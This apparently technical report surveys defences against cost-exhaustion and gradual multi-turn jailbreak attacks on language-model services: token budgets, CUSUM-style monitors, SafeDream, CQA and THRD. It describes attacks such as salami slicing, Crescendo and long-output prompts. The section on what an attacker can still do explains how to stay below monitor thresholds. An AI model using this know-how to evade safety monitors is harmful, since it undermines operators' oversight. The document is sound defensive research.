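This uncertainty doesn't matter much if the concern is cost, because a long text costs the same to process whether it is filler or a contract the user needs to discuss. If someone pastes a 150,000-token text into the first message of a fifty-message chat, it adds 7.5 million input tokens over the whole chat. Those tokens cost $37.50 at $5 per million, the price Zhu and colleagues list for recent Claude Opus models. With perfect caching and no charge for storing the text, they would cost about $4.40.

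In a denial-of-wallet attack, someone other than the attacker pays the bill. The victim could be a company that offers a free support chatbot, the owner of a stolen access key, or a provider that charges a flat monthly fee. An attacker who pays by the token has reason to run up the bill only if the damage to the victim is worth more than the tokens cost.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit software security foundation, covers these attacks in its current list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. "Unbounded consumption", which means letting users make excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, rose from tenth to sixth. A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of the ranking and recorded incidents for one quarter, so the rise mainly reflects practitioners' concern.

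The superseded entry, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, already recommended limits on input size and the number of requests. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account of the new edition, reports that its main theme is cost asymmetry, in which a cheap request triggers very expensive work. Under the new entry, counting requests is no longer enough. It calls for token-based controls, hard spending caps, and circuit breakers for agents, which Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes as limits on loops and on how deeply an agent can call itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that request quotas are still part of the advice.

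A quota on requests is a weak limit because the work per request varies widely. Ten requests of 600 tokens contain 6,000 tokens of input, while ten at a 200,000-token limit contain 2 million, over 300 times as many, yet both count as ten requests. Replies add work too, and a short question can lead to a very long answer.

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage an attacker could do with prompts that cause extremely long outputs. They ran their own service on 16 AI chips and kept the attack below ten requests per minute, a typical limit for commercial services. Throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal, responses took up to 100 times as long, and in extreme cases the service failed completely. Five requests per minute were enough to seriously degrade the service. A cap on input size would not have helped, because the load came from the outputs.

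*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found in tests that very long outputs often left other users' waiting time for the first token almost unchanged, even when malicious requests made up a large share of the traffic. Modern serving software adds a waiting request to the batch as soon as another one finishes, so short requests don't have to wait for long ones.

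Attacks that exhausted the server's memory made other users wait on average 20 to 280 times as long for the first token as the earlier attacks did, and each later token took 1.5 to 4 times as long. These attacks also cost the attacker 30% to 40% less.

The two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Li and colleagues report that their attack saturated both memory and computing capacity. Long outputs may therefore harm other users mainly once memory runs out. Wang and colleagues used a small model on a single graphics processor to analyze earlier attacks, and they assumed that the service had no input filters. A large provider can spread the load over many machines, which should make the same attack harder.

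Long inputs occupy this memory too, because the server stores intermediate results for every token it is working with. Context-stuffing might therefore slow down other users, although neither study tested this. Ordinary traffic offers some support, since Nixon and colleagues found that the longest waits for a first token rose sharply on heavily loaded machines, especially for requests with long inputs. Among honest users, those who work with long documents probably suffer most from an overload.

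An attacker also doesn't need specially optimised prompts to get long outputs. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5, nine types of plainly worded request that invite long answers. With each answer limited to 5,000 tokens, these requests produced much longer answers than ordinary questions did, and many reached the limit. A fixed reminder to be concise reduced the share of very long answers for every type of request on most of the models. The reminder costs almost nothing, but it only lowers the average length and does not cap the total. A strict output limit caps the length for each request, but it cuts off some legitimate answers.

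### A token budget over a sliding window

To limit the total, a service can give each account a budget of *B* tokens for any period of length *W*. It accepts a new request of *c* tokens only if

(tokens used in the last *W*) + *c* ≤ *B*

The period is called a sliding window because it moves forward continuously. If the budget instead reset at the start of each hour, a user could use it up just before ten o'clock and again just after. Nobody knows the length of a reply beforehand, so the service can reserve the maximum output and return the unused part to the budget.

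Consider a service with a budget of 1 million input tokens per hour, a cap of 200,000 tokens per request, and a limit of ten requests per minute. A user sends one request every two minutes, starting at 10,000 tokens and adding 5,000 each time.

| Request | Minutes since the first | Size (tokens) | Total so far (tokens) | Per-request cap | Hourly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | pass | pass |
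| 10 | 18 | 55,000 | 325,000 | pass | pass |
| 18 | 34 | 95,000 | 945,000 | pass | pass |
| 19 | 36 | 100,000 | 1,045,000 | pass | over budget |

The nineteenth request exceeds the budget, even though it is half the permitted size. Without a budget, the user could have sent 30 requests in the hour, the largest with 155,000 tokens, for a total of about 2.5 million. Smaller steps would not get around the budget, because it limits total tokens. The account cannot use more than 24 million input tokens in a day with any pattern of requests.

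But an honest developer could exceed this hourly budget with a single task. The average task in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions took 4.3 minutes and 8.8 requests, which add up to about 1.05 million tokens at the median request size. The total would be much lower if the service counted cached tokens at a tenth of their number, in line with their price.

| Series of requests | Input tokens | Input tokens, with cached ones counted at a tenth |
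|---|---|---|
| Chat of 50 turns | 765,000 | 103,500 |
| One average coding task | about 1,050,000 | about 112,000 |
| The ramp above, continued to 30 requests | 2,475,000 | 387,000 |

These figures assume perfect caching. A weighted budget of 300,000 tokens per hour would allow the chat and the coding task, and stop the ramp at its 26th request. It would also stop a developer during the third coding task of the hour, so a service with both chat users and developers needs a different budget for each. Output tokens should count for more than input tokens, since they cost five times as much on the same Opus models.

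A budget weighted by price limits the bill but doesn't necessarily protect the server. Cached text costs little to reuse, but it still takes up memory while the model processes it. An hourly budget also allows a user to use the full amount in the first minute. Under the unweighted budget, for instance, five requests of 200,000 tokens could arrive together. To protect other users, the service also needs to limit how many tokens one account can have in progress at once.

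## How does a monitor add up weak signals over a sequence?

Risk scores are harder to combine than token counts, which can simply be added. Two requests of 10,000 tokens use as much of a token budget as one request of 20,000. Averaging risk scores, the obvious method, misses attacks in which every request stays below the limit.

### Why averaging fails

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proves this for a weighted average in which later turns count more than earlier ones. If turn *i* has score *s*ᵢ and weight *w*ᵢ, the average is

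Σ*w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ*w*ᵢ

In Corll's example, the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last. If every turn has the same score *s*, the weights cancel and the average is *s*, however many turns there are. If the scores differ, the average can't exceed the highest of them. A service that blocks at 0.7 will therefore never block a conversation whose turns all score below 0.7. The same limit applies to the exponentially weighted average described earlier.

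An operator could reasonably set a lower threshold for the average than for a single turn, because an average of many scores fluctuates less than one score. But harmless turns still pull the average down. With Corll's weights, fifty turns that score 0 followed by four that score 0.5 average about 0.05.

### Peak, persistence and diversity

Corll proposes a different formula for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a model and inspect each request without calling a language model themselves. The proxy searches the user's messages for typical phrases in several categories, such as attempts to switch the model into another mode (weight 0.5) or claims that somebody has authorised an exception (weight 0.3). A turn's score is the sum of the weights of all the categories it matches, up to a maximum of 1. The score for the conversation is

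peak + 0.45*m* + 0.15(*c* − 1) + bonuses

where the peak is the highest score of any turn, *m* is the share of turns that match at least one category, and *c* is the number of different categories matched. The diversity term is zero if there are no matches. A conversation gets a bonus of 0.2 if the scores of at least the last three turns rise strictly, and one of 0.7 if the user sends nearly the same message several times in a row. The proxy caps the total at 1 and blocks the request at 0.7, so repetition alone is enough for a block.

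Suppose each of four turns matches only the 0.5 category. Under averaging, the score is 0.5 and the conversation continues. Under Corll's formula, the score is 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the proxy blocks the conversation. If only the last turn matches, in a category with weight 0.3, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.41, which is well below the threshold.

The formula measures persistence as the share of turns that match, so evidence doesn't keep accumulating as a conversation gets longer. Forty matching turns out of forty score the same 0.95 as four out of four. Without a bonus, a single category's score can't exceed its weight plus 0.45, so a category with a weight below 0.25 can never reach the 0.7 needed for a block. In Corll's tests, a category with weight 0.3 could reach only 0.675 when the persistence factor was 0.375. Raising the factor to 0.400 brought the maximum to exactly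 0.7, and recall rose by 12 percentage points.

Harmless turns also reduce the share. If six of them came before the four matching turns, the score would be 0.68 and the request would pass. The formula depends on suspicious phrases, so it can't add up evidence from a Crescendo conversation that contains none. Corll found that the formula detected no attacks of this kind.

### CUSUM, one request at a time

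Corll cites CUSUM as an inspiration. E. S. Page introduced this method in 1954 for industrial inspection, where a machine may drift slightly out of adjustment without producing any single part that looks wrong. It keeps one number, *G*, which starts at zero. After each request with score *x*, the monitor calculates

*G*(*t*) = max(0, *G*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

and raises an alarm if *G* reaches *h*. The score *x* says how far the request is above the baseline, usually in standard deviations, a measure of how much harmless scores vary. The allowance *k* is the amount that the monitor forgives at every step.

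*Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture (Bourazas, 2026), explains why a plain running total isn't enough. Random fluctuations add up even when nothing has changed, so the total wanders further from zero. After 100 independent harmless scores, its standard deviation is 10, so an alarm level of 5 would be of little use. Subtracting *k* from each score lowers the total during ordinary use, and only scores that stay above *k* can raise it for long.

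The reset at zero keeps a user's harmless requests from offsetting a later attack. Without it, 100 harmless requests with *k* = 0.5 would bring the total to about −50, and a later attack would have to make up all of that before it could cause an alarm. The reset also helps a reviewer investigating an alarm, who can start reading just after *G* was last at zero, where the change probably began.

In a hypothetical example, an attacker's score rises by 0.1 standard deviations per request, with no random variation. The monitor uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

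| Request | Score *x* | *x* − *k* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at request 15. A per-request detector with a limit of 3 standard deviations would flag nothing until request 30, when the score is twice as high as at request 15.

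If the score rises by *d* per request, the alarm comes after about

*k*/*d* + √(2*h*/*d*)

requests, when the score has reached about *k* + √(2*hd*). Smaller steps therefore delay the alarm but also make it go off at a lower score. With steps of 0.01, it comes at request 82 and a score of 0.82, while the single-request limit would take 300 requests and still allow a score of 3. With a limit on single requests, smaller steps cost the attacker only time.

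### The same ramp with noise

Real scores fluctuate, which helps both detectors, because a random peak can set off an alarm before the average score alone would. Statisticians call the average number of observations before an alarm the average run length. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, the manual page for a statistics program, lists run lengths that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 for steadily rising, normally distributed scores. *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, also by Knoth, lists figures from 1991 for a limit of 3.069 standard deviations on each observation. The three versions of CUSUM in the table have different alarm levels, chosen so that each gives a false alarm about once in 1,730 observations.

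| Average rise per request | CUSUM, *k* = 0.25 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.5 | CUSUM, *k* = 0.75 | Single-request limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 4.63 | 3.80 | 3.45 | 3.35 |

For the ramp of 0.1, noise hardly changes CUSUM's detection time, but it cuts the single-request limit's from 30 requests to about 19. CUSUM's advantage is therefore much smaller than in the noise-free example. It is somewhat larger than it appears in the table, because the single-request limit gives a false alarm at least once in every 930 observations or so, nearly twice as often as CUSUM.

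The single limit is slightly faster for steps of a full standard deviation. Bourazas notes that engineers often run both kinds of check together. A service could do the same by keeping its per-request detector for sudden attacks and adding CUSUM for slow ones.

A false alarm every 1,730 requests may sound rare, but a service that handled a million harmless requests would get almost 600 of them.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

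Page designed CUSUM by intuition, and the theory came later. A detector can always react faster if it is allowed more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to hold every detector to the same limit on false alarms. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that Lorden did this in 1971 by comparing only detectors whose average time to a false alarm is at least some number γ. The best of these has the shortest expected delay in the worst case, when the change comes at the worst possible moment and follows the least favourable observations.

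Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches this optimum as γ grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal, according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) derives Lorden's criterion from a general model of how the time of a change is determined, by taking the worst case over everything the model allows. Assuming the worst case makes sense in security because an attacker can choose when to begin.

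The theorem concerns a more general version of CUSUM, in which each observation adds its log-likelihood ratio,

ln(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*))

where *f*₀(*x*) is the probability (or probability density) of the observation in normal use and *f*₁(*x*) is its probability after the change. The ratio is negative on average before the change and positive on average afterwards. If scores are normally distributed and their mean jumps by δ, this is the same as the simple rule with *k* = δ/2, apart from a constant factor.

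Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give the approximate delay when false alarms are rare:

delay ≈ |ln α| / *D*

Here α is the false-alarm rate per observation and *D* is the average log-likelihood ratio after the change. No detector can do much better than this. For normally distributed scores, *D* is δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

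A conversation breaks several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the designer knows both distributions and that the change is sudden and lasting, whereas a ramp keeps rising. It also assumes independent observations, but if a guardrail reads the whole transcript each time, consecutive scores come from nearly the same text and will usually be similar.

Such dependence can greatly increase the false-alarm rate. In one of Bourazas's examples, a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3.502 should give a false alarm every 200 observations, but it gives one every 38 if each observation carries over half of the previous one's deviation from the mean. The usual remedy is to predict each score from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors. This makes CUSUM less sensitive to a lasting rise in the scores, because the rise also raises the predictions. In the same example,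 a rise of 1 in the scores becomes a rise of only 0.5 in the errors.

For monitoring in general, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly suggests that it may make more sense to look for a change in how each score in a stream of interactions depends on the earlier ones than for a change in the scores alone.

### Adding up refusals

The log-likelihood version also works for yes-or-no events such as refusals. Suppose the model normally refuses 2% of a user's requests and the operator considers 10% suspicious. A refusal is five times as likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61. An answer is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it adds ln(0.90/0.98), or −0.085. A user therefore needs 19 answered requests to cancel out one refusal.

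If the true refusal rate is 10%, the total rises by an average of

0.10 × 1.61 − 0.90 × 0.085 ≈ 0.084

per request, and takes about 59 requests to reach an alarm level of 5. This estimate leaves out the resets, which shorten the wait, and the amount by which the last refusal overshoots the alarm level, which lengthens it. The two errors nearly cancel. At a true rate of 2%, false alarms are several thousand requests apart.

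This is far too slow to catch a single jailbreak. Three refusals add at most 4.83, so an alarm needs at least four refusals. The attacker in the earlier example, who deleted three refused messages, would not set off the alarm. Refusals are more useful for monitoring an account over weeks than for stopping a ten-turn conversation.

A monitor could also use a second CUSUM to detect a falling refusal rate. With a normal rate of 2% this would hardly work, because an answered request is almost equally likely whether the rate is 2% or zero. Running two totals also produces more false alarms. If each total alone gives a false alarm every 400 observations, the pair gives one every 200.

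### SafeDream's version

CUSUM needs a score for each turn, which *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) computes from a language model's internal activations. After each user message, and before the reply, the system runs the conversation through Qwen2.5-7B and reads the 3,584 activations at a layer that earlier work had linked to refusals. It measures how strongly these activations point in five safety-related directions, adds 64 learned features, and uses a small neural network to turn the result into a risk *r* between 0 and 1.

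It then converts the risk to log-odds, ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)), and subtracts κ, the average log-odds in harmless conversations. A rise in risk from 0.03 to 0.06 increases the log-odds slightly more than a rise from 0.47 to 0.64, so small changes at low risk can contribute a lot. It adds the difference to a cumulative sum (CUSUM).

The same arithmetic works on the guardrail scores from the invented session at the start, although those scores don't come from a model's activations. Suppose harmless conversations average log-odds of −2.94, which corresponds to a risk of 0.05, and the alarm level is 5.

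| Request | Risk score | Log-odds minus κ | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 1.21 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.62 | 3.88 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 1.90 | 5.77 (alarm) |

The monitor raises an alarm at the sixth request, while the guardrail, which blocks at a score of 0.50, let all ten through. But the programmer who was fixing security software would also trigger the alarm if the guardrail gave those requests the same scores.

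SafeDream can raise the alarm before the total reaches the alarm level. When *G* enters a gray zone below that level, the system simulates how the conversation might continue, using a second small network that predicts how the safety features change after a user message. From the current state, it runs eight three-turn simulations with messages drawn at random from past attacks, and eight more with messages from harmless conversations. It continues the CUSUM in each simulation and raises the alarm if the average final total for the attack simulations is far enough above the average for the harmless ones. In the invented session, a gray zone that began at 2.5 would trigger the simulations at the fifth request.

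Comparing simulated attacks with harmless futures reduces false positives. When Yan and colleagues simulated only attacks, the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 25.6%. Even with this comparison, the gap between the attack and harmless futures measures how easily an attack could succeed from this point, not whether the user intends one. An honest conversation about a sensitive subject could also put the model in a vulnerable state.

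Using log-odds has some theoretical support. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to detecting when a model starts making things up, and draws on a proof that a suitably trained classifier can recover the log-likelihood ratio. Ordinary log-odds differ from that ratio by a constant that depends on the proportion of harmful examples in the training data.

SafeDream subtracts the harmless average instead, which could cause false alarms in long sessions. Harmless turns then add zero on average, so nothing pulls the total back down. Without that pull, classical CUSUM charts give false alarms much more often. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* lists one every 125 observations for *k* = 0 and an alarm level of *h* = 10, but only one about every 940 for *k* = 0.5, even with *h* lowered to 5. The conversations in the main SafeDream test averaged around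 five turns, too few for the problem to show. An operator who expected sessions of hundreds of turns would probably have to raise κ.

SafeDream also needs the model's activations, and the safety-related directions differ between model families. A company that buys access to someone else's model usually gets only text back, so it would have to run a separate open model as the monitor or use a guardrail's scores.

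### Choosing *k* and *h*

The textbook rule is to set *k* to half of the smallest shift worth detecting. If the attack doesn't match that shift, the effect depends on how fast it escalates. On noisy ramps that rise by 0.1 per request, the run lengths for the three values of *k* differ by little more than one request. At 0.001 per request, Zou, Liu and Wang report run lengths of 231 requests for *k* = 0.25 and 317 for *k* = 0.75. A low *k* is therefore better against patient attackers, but a wrong choice isn't disastrous.

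The alarm level *h* then determines the false-alarm rate. Bourazas gives an approximation by David Siegmund for the average number of harmless observations before a false alarm:

(e^(2*kb*) − 2*kb* − 1) / (2*k*²), with *b* = *h* + 1.166

With *k* = 0.5, raising *h* from 5 to 6 increases the average interval between false alarms from about 940 observations to about 2,570. The same formula, with *k* − δ in place of *k*, gives the average time needed to detect a shift of δ. For a shift of one standard deviation, that time rises only from 10.3 to 12.3 observations. The interval between false alarms grows exponentially with *h*, while the detection delay grows roughly linearly, so raising *h* reduces false alarms with relatively little added delay.

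However, an attack that succeeds within ten turns leaves little time to detect it. Short sequences can also justify unusual settings. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) runs a CUSUM over the tokens of a single prompt to find adversarial text. It uses *k* = 0 in its main experiments but gets better results with *k* = −0.5, which adds to the total at every token. In a session with no fixed end, that setting would eventually trigger an alarm for every user.

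The average time between false alarms may also be the wrong target, since a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes an alternative that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm on a harmless sequence to α. It multiplies the likelihood ratios from the beginning, without resets, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α. For α = 1%, the product must reach 100, which means its natural logarithm must reach about 4.6.

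Without resets, harmless requests offset later suspicious ones. In the refusal example, 100 answered requests would bring the logarithm down to −8.5, and it would then take at least nine refusals to set off the alarm, compared with four for CUSUM. This method therefore suits short tasks better than accounts with a long history.

### Baselines, resets and forgetting

A CUSUM depends on an accurate baseline, and an attacker who starts immediately can distort a baseline taken from the same session. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem without an attacker, in which the decline to be detected begins at the first turn. The first planned change came at turn 34, but one of the paper's monitors could not raise an alarm before turn 40 because it had to fill a window of 20 turns and then ignored the next 20 values.

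A CUSUM with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30 removed this delay. In synthetic data with a shift at turn 31, it detected a shift of 0.3 by turn 33 in 45% of cases and a shift of 0.5 in nearly all cases, while the other monitor had detected no shifts by then. But thirty turns is longer than most jailbreaks, so a monitor for gradual escalation should take its baseline from other users' harmless conversations, as SafeDream does.

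After an alarm, the operator can restart the total at zero or at half the alarm level (*h*/2), which makes a second alarm come sooner if the problem continues. Knoth lists figures from 1982 for a CUSUM that detects changes in both directions, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4. Starting at *h*/2 instead of zero cut the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 8.4 observations to 5.3, and the time to a false alarm from 168 to 149. For an account that has just set off a justified alarm, the faster detection is worth the more frequent false alarms.

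CUSUM also doesn't account for the time between requests. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from a statistics software company, notes that CUSUM weights past data equally, unlike an exponentially weighted average. A user who stops at a total of 4.5 and returns a month later is still at 4.5, and one slightly unusual request could then set off the alarm.

The operator could make the total fade, for instance by keeping only 90% of it at each step before adding the new score. But this would limit how high the total can go again. If every request exceeds *k* by 0.4, the total approaches 0.4/0.1 = 4 and never reaches 5. Fading the total based on how long a user is away, rather than with each request, would be safer, although a patient attacker could then wait between messages.

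### What an attacker can still do

Without noise, an attacker whose scores stay below *k* will never set off the alarm. With noise, the alarm will eventually go off, but detection is very slow. By Siegmund's approximation, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, scores averaging 0.25 standard deviations above normal take about 140 requests on average to set it off. If the operator doubles *h* to reduce false alarms, that average rises to about 2,070 requests, while the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation only doubles, from about 10 requests to 20.

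CUSUM does put a firm limit on the total. Each step adds at least *x* − *k* to *G*, so if there has been no alarm after *n* requests, their scores must add up to less than

*kn* + *h*

With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, thirty requests must total less than 20 to avoid an alarm, whereas a limit of 3 on single requests would allow almost 90. In the long run, the attacker can average only 0.5 per request instead of 3, so reaching a distant target takes about six times as many requests. The salami theorem still applies, but with a much smaller permitted step.

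A monitor can avoid committing itself to one value of *k* by testing for many possible rates of harm at once. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses such a monitor for AI agents, with an adversary who can adjust the probability of a harmful outcome in every task. Over *H* tasks, the number of harmful outcomes beyond the normal level before an alarm is at most about

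√(*HL*/2)

where *L* is larger if the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. With *L* = 10, the adversary could cause up to about 220 extra harmful outcomes in 10,000 tasks and 450 in 40,000. The permitted excess per task falls as the deployment gets longer, but the total keeps growing.

These limits apply to the scores, so they limit real harm only if the scores reflect it. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that a CUSUM monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, because the scores did not rise as the theory requires.

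## How well do conversation-level detectors work?

In their developers' own tests, the best detectors that judge whole conversations catch about nine in ten attacks and wrongly flag 1% to 8% of harmless conversations. By comparison, the CUSUM monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks. These results depend heavily on the test data. One detector caught 91% of one type of attack but none of another, and a different detector was nearly perfect when the harmless conversations were invented but mediocre when they were real. If attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate means that almost every alarm is false.

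### Recall and false positives

Three detectors have published recall and false positive rates for whole conversations.

| Detector | Attacks in the test | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak and accumulation formula (Corll) | 588, mostly assembled from stock phrases | 90.8% | 1.2% |
| SafeDream (Yan and colleagues) | XGuard-Train collection | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDream | SafeDialBench collection | 91.8% | 6.6% |
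| SafeDream | SafeMTData collection | 89.7% | 8.0% |
| Hierarchical detector (Hu and colleagues) | 5,856 from 14 sources | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. No public collection of multi-turn prompt injections (attempts to override a model's instructions) existed, so Corll built one by combining 5,529 sentences from a public set of adversarial prompts into 579 conversations and writing nine more by hand. The sentences all fit four of the formula's own categories, so the recall of 90.8% mostly measures how well the formula adds up phrases of the kind it was designed to recognise. Recall was zero on SafeMTData, where the attacks escalate in innocuous language as Crescendo does. Corll considers such attacks out of scope and excludes them from the main result.

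The harmless examples are more realistic, since 10,000 of the 10,066 are real ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. But Corll kept only conversations whose turns were all labeled non-toxic, which probably lowered the false positive rate. Most of the 121 false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI can do. Corll reports tuning the formula on separate data, yet the chart of the tuning runs lists the same 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations as the final test. If the two sets were the same, the results somewhat overstate how well the detector works.

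The hierarchical detector first summarises each turn separately with a small language model. A second network then compares the summaries and can look back at individual words. Hu and colleagues trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 41.7% were attacks. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the general-purpose models they tried, caught 78.3% of the attacks and flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations.

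This comparison favours the trained detector because the training and test data share several sources, and the researchers generated over half of the test attacks themselves. They removed test conversations that repeated text from the training set, but a trained detector can still learn how a particular generator writes, and Claude had no such training.

A fairer baseline is a version of the detector that averages the turn summaries. With the same training data, it caught 75.6% of the attacks and flagged 4.6% of the harmless conversations, so averaging loses evidence in practice as well as in theory. Another version compared the summaries but had no access to the exact wording. It caught 90.8% of the attacks, almost as many as the full detector, but flagged 5.1% of the harmless conversations, so access to the wording mainly prevents false alarms.

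Yan and colleagues took more care to make attacks and harmless conversations comparable. For each attack, they had GPT-4o write a harmless conversation on the same topic with a similar number of turns. SafeDream also depends on the order of the turns. When they shuffled the turns, the detector's AUC fell from 0.908 to 0.633. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

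On XGuard-Train, the largest of the three collections, five guardrails that judged each turn separately caught 52% to 73% of the attacks and flagged 15% to 22% of the harmless conversations. SafeDream did better on both measures, although it had been trained on attacks from the same collection. All the harmless conversations came from one model, and real conversations are messier.

### How early the alarm comes

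An alarm is most useful before the model gives a harmful answer. Yan and colleagues define the lead as the turn at which the model complies minus the turn at which the alarm goes off. SafeDream's average lead was 1.11 turns on XGuard-Train, 1.20 on SafeDialBench and 1.06 on SafeMTData. The five guardrails all had negative leads, between −0.07 and −0.89, so on average they raised the alarm after the model had complied. The best lead for a model retrained to refuse attacks was 0.55, counting its first refusal as the alarm.

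SafeDream's lead depends on the definition of compliance. Yan and colleagues ran three safety classifiers on every reply and counted the model as complying once at least two of them flagged the same reply as harmful. On XGuard-Train, the lead rises to 1.54 turns if all three have to agree and falls to −1.53 turns if one is enough.

An alarm triggered whenever any of these three classifiers flagged a reply would therefore have gone off about one and a half turns before SafeDream's. It would also have had almost no false positives in this test, because the researchers replaced every harmless conversation that any of the three had flagged. Such a sensitive alarm would probably perform much worse on real conversations. But the test doesn't establish that predicting compliance works better than checking the replies closely.

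The simulated futures account for much of the lead. Without them, the lead fell from 1.11 turns to 0.53 and recall fell to 75.4%. Removing CUSUM raised the lead to 1.49 turns and recall to 93.8%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8%.

### Defences judged by the attacks they stop

Other studies measure how often attacks succeed when a defence is in place. Zhang and colleagues tested Cumulative Query Auditing (CQA), their check that judges all of the user's prompts together, without the replies. The table gives attack success rates on GPT-4o, which also served as the judge. For two of the attacks, they also tested a more ordinary filter, in which GPT-4 screens incoming messages.

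| Attack | No defence | Input filter | CQA | Successful attacks that CQA stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salami, prepared in advance | 87% | 84% | 48% | 44.8% |
| Salami, adapted to replies | 91% | not tested | 65% | 28.6% |
| Crescendo | 64% | 42% | 38% | 40.6% |
| CIA, another multi-turn attack | 54% | not tested | 19% | 64.8% |

CQA blocks 44.8% of prepared salami attacks, but it reduces an attacker's successes by only 28.6% when the attacker adapts to the replies. The paper's abstract presents 44.8% as the minimum for salami attacks in general.

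The benefit of reading the prompts together also varies by attack. Against the prepared salami attack, the ordinary filter lowered the success rate by 3 points and CQA lowered it by 39. Against Crescendo, the reductions were 22 and 26 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary filter probably did better against Crescendo because some of Crescendo's messages are suspicious enough for it to catch, while the salami attack avoids any openly harmful message.

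Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, present a defence that also looks at the replies. At each turn, a language model rates the newest message from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the history looks like an attack and whether its own last reply could help someone do harm. With *R* as the rating and *P* as a combined score for the previous turn's two judgments, the risk is

*R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *P*

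Earlier messages count in full when the newest message looks harmless, and not at all when the newest message already has the highest risk rating. The system adds a penalty if the risk has not fallen over three turns. It answers cautiously when the risk score is above 2.0 and refuses when it is above 3.5. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

On one set of harmful requests, THRD reduced the success rate of X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents work together, from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B. On Llama, rating the newest message alone reduced it to 33.3%, which is more than half of the total reduction.

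THRD usually refused early. It first refused at the opening message in 18% of the attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama, and at the second message in 56% and 62%. Shuffling the conversation history had little effect, raising another attack's success rate from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. With so few successes, this test could not have shown a large benefit from keeping the history in order, so it doesn't contradict the SafeDream result.

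The false positive rate is much less certain. Ma and colleagues measured it with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. With THRD, Qwen refused 12.4% of them, up from 9.6%, and Llama refused 18.8%, up from 16.0%. But these are single questions, so they don't test THRD's analysis of the conversation history or its permanent refusal. If THRD wrongly refused 1% of turns, independently, it would lock users out of 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. THRD also added about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama, mostly to reread the history. Many users would find that delay intolerable in a chat.

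### The length confound

A detector can get an excellent score without recognising attacks if the conversations in each group differ in length. In an extreme case, Ozmen and Majumdar trained classifiers to tell successful Crescendo attacks from failed ones by the path of the conversation. The classifiers reached an AUC of 0.991 almost entirely from the number of turns, because the successful attacks were much shorter.

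Removing the number of turns from the classifiers' inputs made almost no difference, because another input, path length, provided the same information. Path length is the sum of the distances in meaning between consecutive messages, so every extra message adds to it. Removing the turn count alone therefore doesn't stop a classifier from using conversation length, since any input that accumulates over a conversation can replace it.

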